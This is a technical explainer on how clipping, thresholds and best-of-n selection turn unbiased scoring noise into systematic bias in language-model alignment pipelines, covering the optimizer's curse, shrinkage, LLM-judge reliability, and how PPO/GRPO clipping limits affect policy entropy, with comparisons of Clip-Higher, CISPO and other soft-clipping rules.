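# How clipping, thresholds and selection turn random error into systematic bias in AI alignment pipelines

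## How an error that averages to zero becomes a bias

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. With large language models, much of this work relies on scores that represent judgments about how helpful an answer is, how harmful a request is, or how valuable a document is as training data. All of these scores contain random error, which tends to cancel over many measurements. But if a step in the pipeline caps the scores, compares them with a cut-off or keeps only the highest one, the errors may no longer cancel, leaving a bias in one direction.

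In a typical pipeline, a language model receives a prompt and randomly samples several responses from the many it could produce. Scorers then rate the responses. A scorer can be a person, a program that compares an answer with a key, a second language model acting as a judge, or a reward model, which has learned to predict how good people would judge a response to be. In training, the developer uses the ratings to choose which responses to reinforce, that is, make more probable. Once the model is in use, the ratings can determine which of several responses the user sees, or whether a filter blocks the request. Developers also use such ratings to decide which texts to keep in a training set and which version of a model to release.

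Suppose a response has a true quality of 0.9 on some scale, and its scorer returns 0.7 half the time and 1.1 the other half. Every score is off by 0.2, but the scores average 0.9. Error is called unbiased noise when it averages to zero in this way at each true value separately. A scorer that marks every good response down by 0.2 and every bad one up by 0.2 doesn't meet this condition. Its errors average to zero over a collection with equal numbers of each, but they can be predicted from the quality of the response.

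Noise can cause two kinds of bias. Estimate bias occurs when a reported number is too high or too low on average. Outcome bias occurs when noise shifts what the pipeline keeps, blocks or reinforces in one direction. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone, and a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

### Clipping

Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, does this to ratios of token probabilities. If the scorer described above is capped at 1.0, the reading of 0.7 stays the same, the reading of 1.1 becomes 1.0, and the average drops from 0.9 to 0.85. The true value is below the cap, but the average still falls because the cap reduces only the upward errors. A floor does the opposite and raises the average.

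If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the loss depends on how many σ the true value is below the cap. A response whose true value is exactly at the cap loses 0.40σ on average. One σ below the cap, the average loss is 0.08σ, and two σ below, it is less than 0.01σ. The bias is therefore concentrated near the cap, where it also shrinks real differences between responses. If one response's true value is at the cap and another's is one σ below it, their average scores differ by σ before clipping and by 0.68σ afterwards.

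By Jensen's inequality, passing a noisy value through a curve that bends downward gives an average below the curve's value at the true point, and a curve that bends upward gives an average above it. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) applies this to the absolute value. When the true effect is zero, dropping the sign of an unbiased estimate raises its average error from zero to about 0.8 standard errors.

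### Thresholds

A threshold is a cut-off score that turns a graded measurement into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose 1,000 responses all have a true quality of 0, a scorer adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a rule keeps every response that scores above 1. About 159 responses pass, with an average score of 1.53. The 841 rejected responses average −0.29, so the errors across all 1,000 still average zero. Anyone who looks only at the accepted responses will overestimate their quality, because the threshold kept only those with large positive errors.

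van Zwet and Cator studied this problem in research findings, where the threshold is statistical significance. They proved that the estimates which clear the bar exaggerate the size of the effect on average, and that the exaggeration grows with the standard error and with the height of the bar. A stricter bar thus makes the scores of accepted items less trustworthy as statements of size, even where it improves the items.

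The example so far shows estimate bias. Outcome bias appears when true quality also varies, here with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of responses now have a true quality above a bar of 1, but about 24% score above it, because noise spreads the scores more widely than the qualities and so puts more of them above a high bar. Those that pass score 1.83 on average, but their true quality averages 0.92. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the general rule for normally distributed errors: whenever the bar is above the average quality, more noise makes more items pass and lowers the average quality of those that pass. When the bar is below the average, noise makes too many items fail. When the bar is exactly at the average, half of the items pass with or without noise, though noise still puts individual items on the wrong side and inflates the scores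 of those that pass.

Arbuzov's model covers whole chains of such steps. Each score is the sum of true quality, a lasting evaluator bias, and new noise for each judgment. Each step averages the scores, takes the highest, applies a threshold, or keeps a fixed number of the highest. The formulas follow exactly from these assumptions, but how well real evaluators fit them is less certain, because Arbuzov offers mechanisms for 31 reported patterns and compares magnitudes with measurements for only one, the disagreement between committees reviewing the same conference papers.

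### Taking the highest score

Selection uses noisy scores to decide which items to keep, and in its purest form it keeps only the top one. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the resulting error in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The winner's curse in auctions is closely related. When several people bid for something worth the same to all of them, the winner has probably overestimated its value.

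*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's basic example, in which three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overestimates its option's value by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

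Ben-Haim's lecture notes also contain a short proof that the effect is general. The winner's score is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The winner's error, its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option is fixed before scoring, so its error averages zero, and the winner's error must average zero or more. The proof does not require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

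Real differences between the options reduce the excess, though more slowly than the original article suggested. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces one set of the article's figures, which came from a faulty simulation. For three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54; the article gave 0.22. The best option is chosen 73% of the time in that case. When the true values are 3 apart, it is chosen 98% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

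Selection creates less bias when the options share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the option with the higher estimate is overestimated by half that amount on average. If both errors always move together, the average error of the selected estimate is zero.

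### How much of a winner's lead is real

In most pipelines the options do differ, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. The normal case shows how much. Let true quality vary across responses with standard deviation τ around some average, and let the scorer add independent noise with standard deviation σ. The scores then have a variance of τ² + σ². Write mₙ for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (0.85 for three draws, 1.77 for sixteen, 1.87 for twenty). The highest of n scores exceeds the average by

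mₙ × √(τ² + σ²).

A high score is partly quality and partly luck. For normal variables the two parts contribute, on average, in proportion to their variances. The share that belongs to quality is the reliability of the scores:

λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The winner's true quality therefore exceeds the average by only λ times its lead in score, or mₙ × τ² / √(τ² + σ²). With sixteen responses and τ = σ = 1, the winning score is about 2.50 above the average, but the response itself is only about half that much, 1.25, better than average. The following figures vary only the noise, keeping sixteen responses and τ = 1.

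| Noise σ | Reliability λ | Winner's lead in score | Winner's lead in true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

When the scorer is noisier, the top-scoring response has a higher score but is actually worse. Someone who looked only at the top score would conclude that the noisiest scorer in the table was finding the best responses.

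The table also shows two separate losses. At σ = 1, the winner's score overstates its true value by 1.25, and the winner is truly worth 0.52 less than the best response in the group, which a perfect scorer would have picked. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), which studies experiments that compare several treatments, defines the second loss, regret, as the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. It shows that the overstatement equals regret plus the gap between the winning score and the best option's true value (here, 1.25 = 0.52 + 0.73). Regret depends only on which option wins, so correcting the winner's score afterward does not reduce it. In the paper's simulations, no correction was best for every purpose, and some made estimates so variable that an experimenter could no longer tell whether the winner beat the existing default.

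The top score can greatly overstate accuracy even when the option it selects is nearly the best. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, scored eight configurations of one language model on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning benchmark, with a budget of 64 questions. When each configuration had its own eight questions, the top score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 18.9 percentage points on average, but the chosen configuration was only 2.5 points worse than the best. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, these figures fell to 3.1 and 0.4 points, partly because each configuration answered eight times as many questions and partly because an easy batch raises all the scores together.

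That pattern fits *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, which attributes the error to the naive estimate and not to the decision. This is right when every option's score is equally noisy, because the highest score is then the best available guide to the best option. It fails when some scores are noisier than others. Arbuzov considers ten equally valuable options whose noise ranges from 0.2 to 1.1. The noisiest option wins 20.5% of the time and the most precisely measured one 0.85%, compared with 10% if all were equally likely to win. Although every score is unbiased, choosing the highest one favors options with noisier scores, which is an outcome bias with a predictable direction.

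### Shrinkage

Shrinkage can correct this bias by pulling each score toward the average in proportion to its unreliability. With normal distributions, the corrected score is the average plus the reliability λ times the score's distance from the average. A winner that scores 2.50 above average with a reliability of 0.5 is corrected to 1.25 above average, which is its expected true quality. Smith and Winkler proposed the same remedy in Bayesian terms, combining each estimate with prior knowledge about such options and then choosing by the result. If the prior is right, this removes the optimizer's curse.

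Shrinkage corrects scores without changing their ranking when all of them are equally noisy, but it can change which response wins when the noise differs. Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One response scores 3 from a scorer with noise of σ = 2, and another scores 2 from a scorer with σ = 0.5. Multiplying each score by its reliability, 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second, gives corrected values of 0.6 and 1.6, which reverses the order. *SAGE* (2026), a method that improves prompts by testing variants and promoting the best, uses this formula to correct the gains it reports. The noise in its deployment data was larger than the true spread between variants, so the corrections were substantial.

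Whether a shrunken score is unbiased depends on what one holds fixed, as van Zwet and Cator explain. Among responses with the same true value, raw scores are right on average and shrunken scores are too close to the middle. At a reliability of 0.5, for example, responses with a true value of 2 get raw scores that average 2 and shrunken scores that average 1. Among responses with the same raw score, however, the shrunken score matches the average true value, while the raw score is too extreme. A pipeline selects responses by their scores, without access to their true values, so it needs this second property when it reports the value of what it selected. The drawback is that shrinkage underrates truly exceptional responses.

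Shrinkage also requires an estimate of λ, and Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because someone has to supply the distributions. Repeated scoring provides some of this information. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, score the same responses 50 times and found reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.77, so noise made up 42% and 23% of the variance in their scores.

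A reliability measured on one set of responses may not hold on another, because λ depends on τ as well as σ. A scorer with σ = 1 has a reliability of 0.5 when true quality has a spread of 1, but 0.2 when the spread is 0.5. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a language-model judge with a reliability coefficient of 0.52 on a set of responses where an error-free scorer would also have had a coefficient of 0.52. Reliability measured over answers to many different questions is probably too high an estimate for choosing among sixteen answers to one question, since those answers vary less in quality.

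Repeated scoring can also miss part of the error. A judge that gives a response the same score every time may still rate one response too high and an equally good one too low. Selection favors overrated responses whether the error is fixed or varies between repetitions. Arbuzov's formula for the winner's overstatement therefore uses the variance of the whole error, and an estimate of σ from repeated scoring alone will be too small.

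### When noise does no harm

Errors that average to zero still average to zero after later steps if every step is linear. Averaging is linear, and so is multiplying by a constant or updating a model in proportion to the reward. The errors make the result less precise, but more data restores the precision.

Linearity can preserve the direction of the expected update even when the errors are biased. If a checker marks answers right or wrong and some marks flip at random, the flips can only lower a right answer's reward and raise a wrong one's. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) analyzes this effect in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Without clipping, the expected update for a prompt is the clean update times a factor that is positive as long as the two flip rates add up to less than one, so the direction stays the same. The factor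 varies between prompts because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which flipping changes. If 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong answers are mismarked, the factor is 0.8 for a prompt on which half of the answers are right and about 0.62 for one on which nine in ten are. The noise therefore shifts weight from the easier prompt to the harder one.

Clipping also adds no bias when the limits and the noise are both symmetric about the true value. If scores are clipped to between 0 and 1 and the noise is plus or minus 0.6, a response worth 0.5 gets readings of 0 and 1, which still average 0.5. But only responses in the middle of the range have this symmetry. A response worth 0.9 gets readings of 0.3 and 1, which average 0.65.

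The most practical protection is to score the selected item again with fresh, independent noise. In the example with sixteen responses, the winner's new score is, in expectation, 1.25 above the average, which is its true lead, because the winner was not chosen for being lucky on the new measurement. Rescoring removes only the estimate bias, because it doesn't change which response was selected. It also fails if someone rescores several finalists and reports the highest new score, because that score was again selected partly for its noise.

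This problem appeared early in machine learning, in Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation. Each update moves an estimate toward the immediate reward plus the highest estimated value in the next situation, slightly discounted. That highest value is the maximum of several noisy numbers, so it is too high on average. The excess enters the new estimate and spreads through later updates. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated this on roulette, with 170 possible bets and the option of walking away for $0. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents per dollar on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning with one standard schedule of learning rates valued every bet at more than $20.

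van Hasselt's remedy was to keep two sets of estimates from separate experience, one to pick the action and the other to value it. The resulting value is right on average for the action picked. As an estimate of the best action's value it can be too low, because the pick is sometimes wrong. On roulette the estimates approached the true values much faster.

The two sets must be independent. Double DQN, a version for neural networks, takes its valuation from an older copy of the same network, whose errors resemble those of the current one. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025), which uses "maximization bias" and "optimizer's curse" as names for the same thing, found that Double DQN still overestimates. Training two value functions on each other's estimates reduced the overestimation further, and this method beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

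### Scorers that were biased from the start

Some scorers are wrong in one direction before any clipping or selection. A judge may favor long answers, or grade everything harshly. More measurements do not correct this, because "replication sharpens a biased estimate," as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) puts it. The paper tested twelve language models as essay graders. Nine were consistent enough to reach a conventional reliability standard of 0.80 with a single scoring, and the other three with two, but each judge's scores were still off in its own direction.

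Systematic differences between model providers can affect scores about as much as differences between the texts being scored. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores seven models gave the same texts. Differences between the texts accounted for 34.4% of the variation, and systematic differences between the models' providers for 33.4%. The rest came from noise and from differences in how individual models scored particular texts.

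The effect of a biased scorer depends on how its scores are used. If one judge rates every response 0.5 too high, the highest-scoring response stays the same, but more responses pass a fixed threshold and more hit a cap. A bias toward one kind of response also interacts with noise. Suppose a judge adds 0.7 to responses in one style and subtracts 0.7 from those in another, and the two styles are equally good on average. To pass the same threshold, a response in the disfavored style needs a score 1.4 higher before the adjustment. Arbuzov shows that the true difference in quality at the threshold is 1.4 times the reliability λ, or 1.12 if λ is 0.8, because part of that higher score is noise.

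Adding judges reduces bias only to the extent that their biases differ. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove about as much bias as 1.1 independent judges would. If their noise is independent, averaging cuts it to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel's scores look far more trustworthy than they are.

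## What PPO clipping discards and how that changes the model

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) discard part of the update once the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) has moved far enough within one round of training, so their updates are not proportional to the reward. Which part they discard depends on the sign of the advantage, so positive and negative errors no longer cancel. In pretrained language models, the resulting bias usually makes the model's choices less varied.

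### Which updates the limits remove

At the start of a round, the current model writes a batch of responses and a scorer rates them. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so the trainer usually makes several updates from the same batch. Each response gets an advantage A, which is how much better it scored than expected for its prompt. In GRPO, the expected score is the average score of the prompt's group of responses. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

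For each token, the trainer also computes the probability ratio r. This is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy, the one that wrote the batch. The trainer then adjusts the model to increase the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A).

The clip function keeps the ratio r between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high. PPO and GRPO originally used the same ε on both sides, commonly 0.2, which gives a band from 0.8 to 1.2. When the objective takes the clipped value, it no longer changes with r, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which the trainer moves the model. This happens in only two of the four cases outside the band, because the objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su,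 Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this case by case.

| Advantage | Ratio | Value of the objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1 + ε_high | (1 + ε_high) × A | Lost |
| Negative | Below 1 − ε_low | (1 − ε_low) × A | Lost |
| Positive | Below 1 − ε_low | r × A | Kept |
| Negative | Above 1 + ε_high | r × A | Kept |

With ε at 0.2, a token from a good response stops contributing gradient once its probability is more than 20% above its value before training on the batch. A token from a bad response stops contributing once its probability is more than 20% below that value. A token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction keeps its gradient, so training can undo the change. Clipping removes only the token's own gradient, so updates for other tokens can still push its probability further past the limit.

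### What happens to a random advantage

Suppose the rewards carry no information, and each token's advantage A is +1 or −1 with equal probability. When the probability ratio r is inside the clipping band, the slope of the objective with respect to r is A, which averages zero. Above the band, a positive advantage gives a slope of zero and a negative one gives −1, so the average is −0.5. Below the band, a positive advantage gives +1 and a negative one gives zero, so the average is +0.5. On average, training on pure noise therefore makes tokens with ratios above the band less likely and tokens with ratios below it more likely.

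The same holds for any random advantage that averages zero, even an asymmetric one, because its positive and negative parts are equally large on average and each limit removes only one of them.

This derivation assumes that a token's advantage is unrelated to its ratio. That is reasonable when each response is used in only one update, because updates on other responses have then moved the ratio. If the trainer reuses the same responses, a token's ratio is often above the band because of the token's own positive advantage. The upper limit then mostly keeps the trainer from reinforcing the same noise again, and the pull back toward the band is weaker.

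In the first update of a round, the current and old policies are identical, so every ratio is one and clipping does nothing. Clipping has an effect only when there are several updates per batch, or when there is a numerical mismatch between the software that generates the responses and the software that trains on them. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, 2026) describe each round as one correct step followed by increasingly biased ones. They prove that, with exact gradients, the bias is at most proportional to the distance between the current parameters and those that produced the batch.

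### Why the pull has a direction

Clipping's pull toward the old policy affects rare and common tokens differently, because the limits apply to the ratio of new to old probability. With ε at 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. A token at 0.9 can never reach it, because that would require a probability of 1.08. The same is true of every token with an old probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.833.

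Tokens below that point also differ in how easily they reach the upper limit. A language model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the other logits stay fixed, a token's logit needs to rise by only 0.18 to raise its probability from 0.01 to 0.012. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 takes a rise of 0.41, and going from 0.8 to 0.96 takes 1.79. Rare tokens also reach the lower limit more easily. A token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.008 when its logit drops by 0.23, but the logit has to drop by 1.25 for the probability to fall from 0.9 to 0.72.

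*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source reinforcement learning system for language models, found that tokens clipped at the upper limit during training had an average probability below 0.2. *DLER* (2025), a paper on training models to reason more briefly, found that tokens clipped at either limit tended to have lower probabilities than unclipped tokens and to occur where the model was less certain of the next word. This was especially true at the upper limit. Many of the clipped tokens were transitional words that matter for reasoning.

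The upper limit makes the model's output less varied because it keeps rare tokens from becoming more common, which leaves probability with the tokens that already dominate. The lower limit preserves some variety by keeping rare tokens from becoming rarer.

### How each limit changes entropy

The usual measure of this variety is policy entropy, H = −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of token a and the sum is over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1 and highest when all tokens are equally likely. It often falls during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, until the model is almost deterministic. Researchers call this entropy collapse. It is a problem because a model that always uses the same approach stops finding better ones.

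Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the change in entropy from one small update into a part due to the rewards, a part due to the lower limit and a part due to the upper limit. Their formula uses the quantity

Q(a) = π(a) × (log π(a) + H),

which is positive for tokens that are more probable than e^(−H) and negative for less probable ones. Raising the logit of a token with positive Q lowers entropy, and raising the logit of a token with negative Q increases it. When the rewards are pure noise, their part vanishes, and the change in entropy is approximately a positive constant times

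p × (E[Q] − E[Q | below]) − q × (E[Q] − E[Q | above]).

Here p is the probability that the current policy picks a token whose ratio is below the band, and q is the probability that it picks one above it. E[Q] is the average of Q over all tokens, weighted by their probability. Of the other two averages, one covers only the tokens below the band and the other only those above it. The constant combines the learning rate, the noise size, and how often the model reaches this point in a text. With informative rewards, the formula keeps both clipping terms but weights each token by the advantage that clipping discards, and it gains a separate term from the rewards.

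Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each. Its entropy is 0.56. Q is 0.40 for the leading token and −0.04 for each of the others, and its average is 0.36. If the limits catch only the rare tokens, both expressions in parentheses equal 0.40. The first term is then positive and the second, with its minus sign, is negative, so the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. The net effect depends on which limit catches more probability.

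If all tokens are equally likely, log π(a) equals −H for every token, so Q is zero and neither limit changes entropy to this order of approximation. Park and colleagues tested this with a randomly initialized Qwen2.5-1.5B model, whose predictions are nearly uniform. Clipping almost never occurred with the usual band, so they narrowed it to 2% on either side. Entropy then varied by less than 0.0001 over 30 epochs of training with random rewards. The bias therefore comes from the combination of clipping and a pretrained model's uneven probabilities.

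### How often one token dominates

Park and colleagues prove that the two limits have these signs under a "heavy head" assumption, meaning that the leading token has almost all the probability. A small update then cannot move that token out of the band, so the limits clip only rare tokens, all of which have negative Q. The proof covers a single step based on one sampled token, in a simplified model with separate parameters for every context. It also requires the sampled token to be the leading one, which is likely under the heavy-head assumption.

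They measured how often the assumption holds by counting the positions in generated text where the most probable token exceeded a given probability.

| Model and problems | At least 0.7 | At least 0.9 | At least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, grade-school math, before training | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| The same model after 360 training steps | 97% | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, grade-school math | 96% | 91% | 84% |
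| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, graduate-level science | 92% | 85% | 76% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct, grade-school math | 80% | 66% | 50% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct, graduate-level science | 90% | 82% | 70% |

The last column is the most relevant to the proof. The theorem's condition becomes stricter as the vocabulary grows, and for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens it requires the most likely token to have a probability of about 0.987. Depending on the model and task, roughly half to six-sevenths of positions meet a threshold close to that. The argument relies on experiments for the remaining positions, where the model is less sure how to continue and clipping could change its behavior most.

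The bias may also reinforce the conditions under which it arises. According to the figures, the share of positions with a dominant token rose during training, so the proof applied to more positions.

### What the experiments found

Park and colleagues ran the most direct test, which isolates a single update. They took versions of Qwen2.5-3B from three training runs, at three stages each, and trained them further on stored batches of responses with real GRPO advantages. After a shared first update, which clipping cannot affect, they copied the full state of the model and its optimizer, AdamW. They then made the second update with no clipping limits, only the lower limit, only the upper limit, or both, and compared the entropy of the four resulting models on the same texts.

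Adding the lower limit raised entropy by 0.00054 without the upper limit and by 0.00064 with it. Adding the upper limit lowered entropy by 0.00157 without the lower limit and by 0.00148 with it. Together, the two limits lowered entropy by about 0.00094 in one update, which is small, but training makes hundreds or thousands of updates. The test also shows that the lower limit still raises entropy and the upper limit still lowers it in a real network, where all tokens share parameters and the optimizer carries over part of earlier updates.

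Longer runs with random rewards gave the same result. With the band at 0.8 to 1.2, the upper limit had more effect than the lower one, and entropy fell. Entropy also fell in small Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with equal limits on both sides. In the Qwen model, it fell whether the random rewards were coin flips, weighted coin flips or normally distributed numbers. It still fell with a mild penalty for moving away from the original model. Training on random rewards sometimes raises test accuracy, and whether the loss of entropy explains those gains is a separate question.

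Park and colleagues do not explain why the upper limit has the stronger effect. One likely reason is that the limits are proportionally uneven. A token reaches the upper limit when its probability grows by a factor of 1.2, but its probability has to shrink by a factor of 1.25 to reach the lower one. Tokens that have become more likely also have more probability than tokens that have become less likely, which makes q larger relative to p.

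Real rewards lower entropy even without clipping, because training suppresses lines of reasoning that lead to wrong answers. Removing the upper clipping limit increased entropy under random rewards but only slowed its fall under real rewards. Clipping is one of several causes of entropy collapse, and we cannot expect changing the limits to remove the others.

To test whether the difference affects performance, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with both limits, with only the lower one, and with only the upper one. They sampled 32 answers to each test problem and computed two scores. Pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer, and mean@32 is the share of all answers that are correct. The table gives averages over four benchmarks, with the standard deviation across three training runs.

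| Limits in use | Pass@32 | Mean@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with ε = 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| Lower only | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |
| Upper only | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |

Without the upper limit, the model solved more problems at least once, but its typical answer was no more accurate, as one would expect if its answers were more varied. The evidence is only suggestive, since the 5.0-point gain is about twice its standard error, with three runs per setting. The largest gain was on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, where pass@32 rose from 26.3 to 38.2. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, the average fell slightly and varied widely between runs. The drop without the lower limit is too small to distinguish from chance.

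In a search over 15 combinations of clipping limits with a 3B model, tested on grade-school math, higher entropy also went with higher pass@32, but not clearly with higher mean@32. A tight lower limit can overcorrect and raise entropy too far. When ε_low was 0.1, entropy grew out of control at every upper limit tested, though it did not at 0.15.

### Moving the limits

The simplest correction is to raise only the upper limit. *DAPO* introduced this rule as Clip-Higher, which usually allows probability ratios from 0.8 to 1.28. A token with probability 0.01 can then reach 0.0128 before it loses its gradient. *DAPO* leaves ε_low unchanged because a larger value would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens toward zero. Park and colleagues' formula supports this choice, since loosening the lower limit removes the part of clipping that raises entropy.

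Raising the upper clipping limit makes the bias smaller without changing its direction. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in reinforcement learning runs, reports that Clip-Higher delayed entropy collapse but did not prevent it. This is consistent with the decomposition, because the upper limit still clips, though later, and the rewards continue to reduce entropy.

The usual explanation for why Clip-Higher works is that it lets useful rare tokens become established. *POPE* (2026), a paper on learning from hard problems, argues instead that a few updates are not enough to make a rare successful solution likely as a whole. They disproportionately raise the probability of some of its tokens, often words such as "Wait" that leave many continuations open, while confidence in the previously likely tokens declines. On this account, part of the added entropy comes from an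 incomplete update, so higher entropy alone does not prove that the model has learned new solutions.

Clip-Higher's effect on accuracy also varies. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared clipping rules on competition mathematics, keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. On Qwen3-1.7B, mean accuracy over eight answers was 18.1 ± 0.6% with Clip-Higher and 19.8 ± 0.1% with the ordinary band, over three runs each. On the larger Qwen3-8B, final accuracy in the paper's main comparison was 31.4% with Clip-Higher and 24.8% with the ordinary band.

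Wu and colleagues propose setting the limits by how far the policy has moved. Their rule keeps a token's gradient as long as r − 1 − log r is at most δ. This expression estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from a single token. With δ at 0.07, the rule is equivalent to limits of 0.671 and 1.422, which widen the band on both sides, but more on the upper side.

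The new rule reached 23.4 ± 1.0% on Qwen3-1.7B, while a symmetric band with a tuned ε reached 22.6 ± 0.6%. Most of the improvement over the default band may therefore come from better limits rather than from the divergence measure. The new rule also applies the same band to every token, so rare tokens still reach the limits first, and the cause of the directional bias remains.

Dynamic clipping, another rule in the comparison, addresses that cause by making the limits depend on the token's old probability, π_old. Its upper limit is 0.5 + 0.5 × √(1 + 4ε/π_old). With ε at 0.2, a token at 0.01 can grow by a factor of 5, to 0.05, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of about 1.19. On Qwen3-8B, dynamic clipping had the highest final pass rate over eight answers, 53.9%, just ahead of the divergence rule's 53.6%. On Qwen3-1.7B it reached 35.7%, only slightly better than the ordinary band's 34.5%.

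### Keeping every token's gradient

CISPO (Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization) changes what the limits apply to. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, introduced it to avoid dropping tokens with large updates. Each token contributes

ŵ × A × ∇ log π,

where ∇ log π is the direction that makes the token more probable and the weight ŵ is the ratio r, capped at the limits. The trainer treats ŵ as a fixed number, so a token beyond a limit gets a capped weight and still contributes.

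This removes the pull described above because the weight is the same for positive and negative advantages, so a random advantage that averages zero still averages zero after multiplication. The remaining bias affects real signals. A token with a ratio of 1.5 should count 1.5 times to correct for the old policy having generated the batch, but with a cap of 1.2 it counts only 1.2 times. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes capping as a trade-off that adds bias but controls variance. An uncapped weight would avoid this bias, but a few tokens with very large ratios could dominate an update.

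*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) continues to use CISPO, with an upper cap and a lower limit of zero on each token's importance weight, so tokens that have become improbable count for very little. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent methods.

*From log π to π* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) groups CISPO with several related methods as soft clipping. Like CISPO, these methods keep the gradient that PPO would drop. GPPO uses PPO's weights in the cases where PPO keeps the gradient and a capped weight in the two cases where PPO drops it. DGPO, the paper's own method, lets the weight change gradually beyond the limits.

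Each rule's weights determine how much of the noise bias it leaves. The following table shows the average weight on ∇ log π when the advantage is random with an average of zero. The unit is the average advantage, counting negative advantages as zero. A negative number means that noise makes the token less probable.

| Rule | Ratio 0.75 | Ratio 1.25 | Ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO, band 0.8 to 1.2 | +0.75 | −1.25 | −1.50 |
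| Clip-Higher, band 0.8 to 1.28 | +0.75 | 0 | −1.50 |
| Divergence rule, δ = 0.07 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 |
| CISPO, caps at 0.8 and 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPPO, caps at 0.8 and 1.2 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| DGPO, basic setting, ε = 0.2 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.30 |

Moving a clipping limit removes the bias as far as the new limit but leaves it at full strength beyond. Soft clipping leaves a much smaller bias that grows gradually with the ratio. GPPO reverses the bias below the clipping band, so noise there pushes token probabilities slightly further down.

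The rules rank differently when the rewards are informative, and a rule that is unbiased under pure noise can still distort a real signal. Fu and colleagues compared each rule's weight with the true ratio and found that GRPO's was furthest off beyond the limits where PPO drops the gradient. In the two cases where GRPO keeps the gradient, its weight is exact, while CISPO's is off because CISPO caps the ratio regardless of the advantage's sign.

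Soft clipping has a weakness at low probabilities. A fixed weight on ∇ log π is equivalent to a weight on ∇π proportional to 1/π, which grows without limit as the probability of a token with negative advantage approaches zero. Fu and colleagues identify this as a source of unstable training in CISPO and GPPO. DGPO reduces the weight as the probability falls. In their experiments with models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, it outperformed the other methods on mathematics benchmarks.

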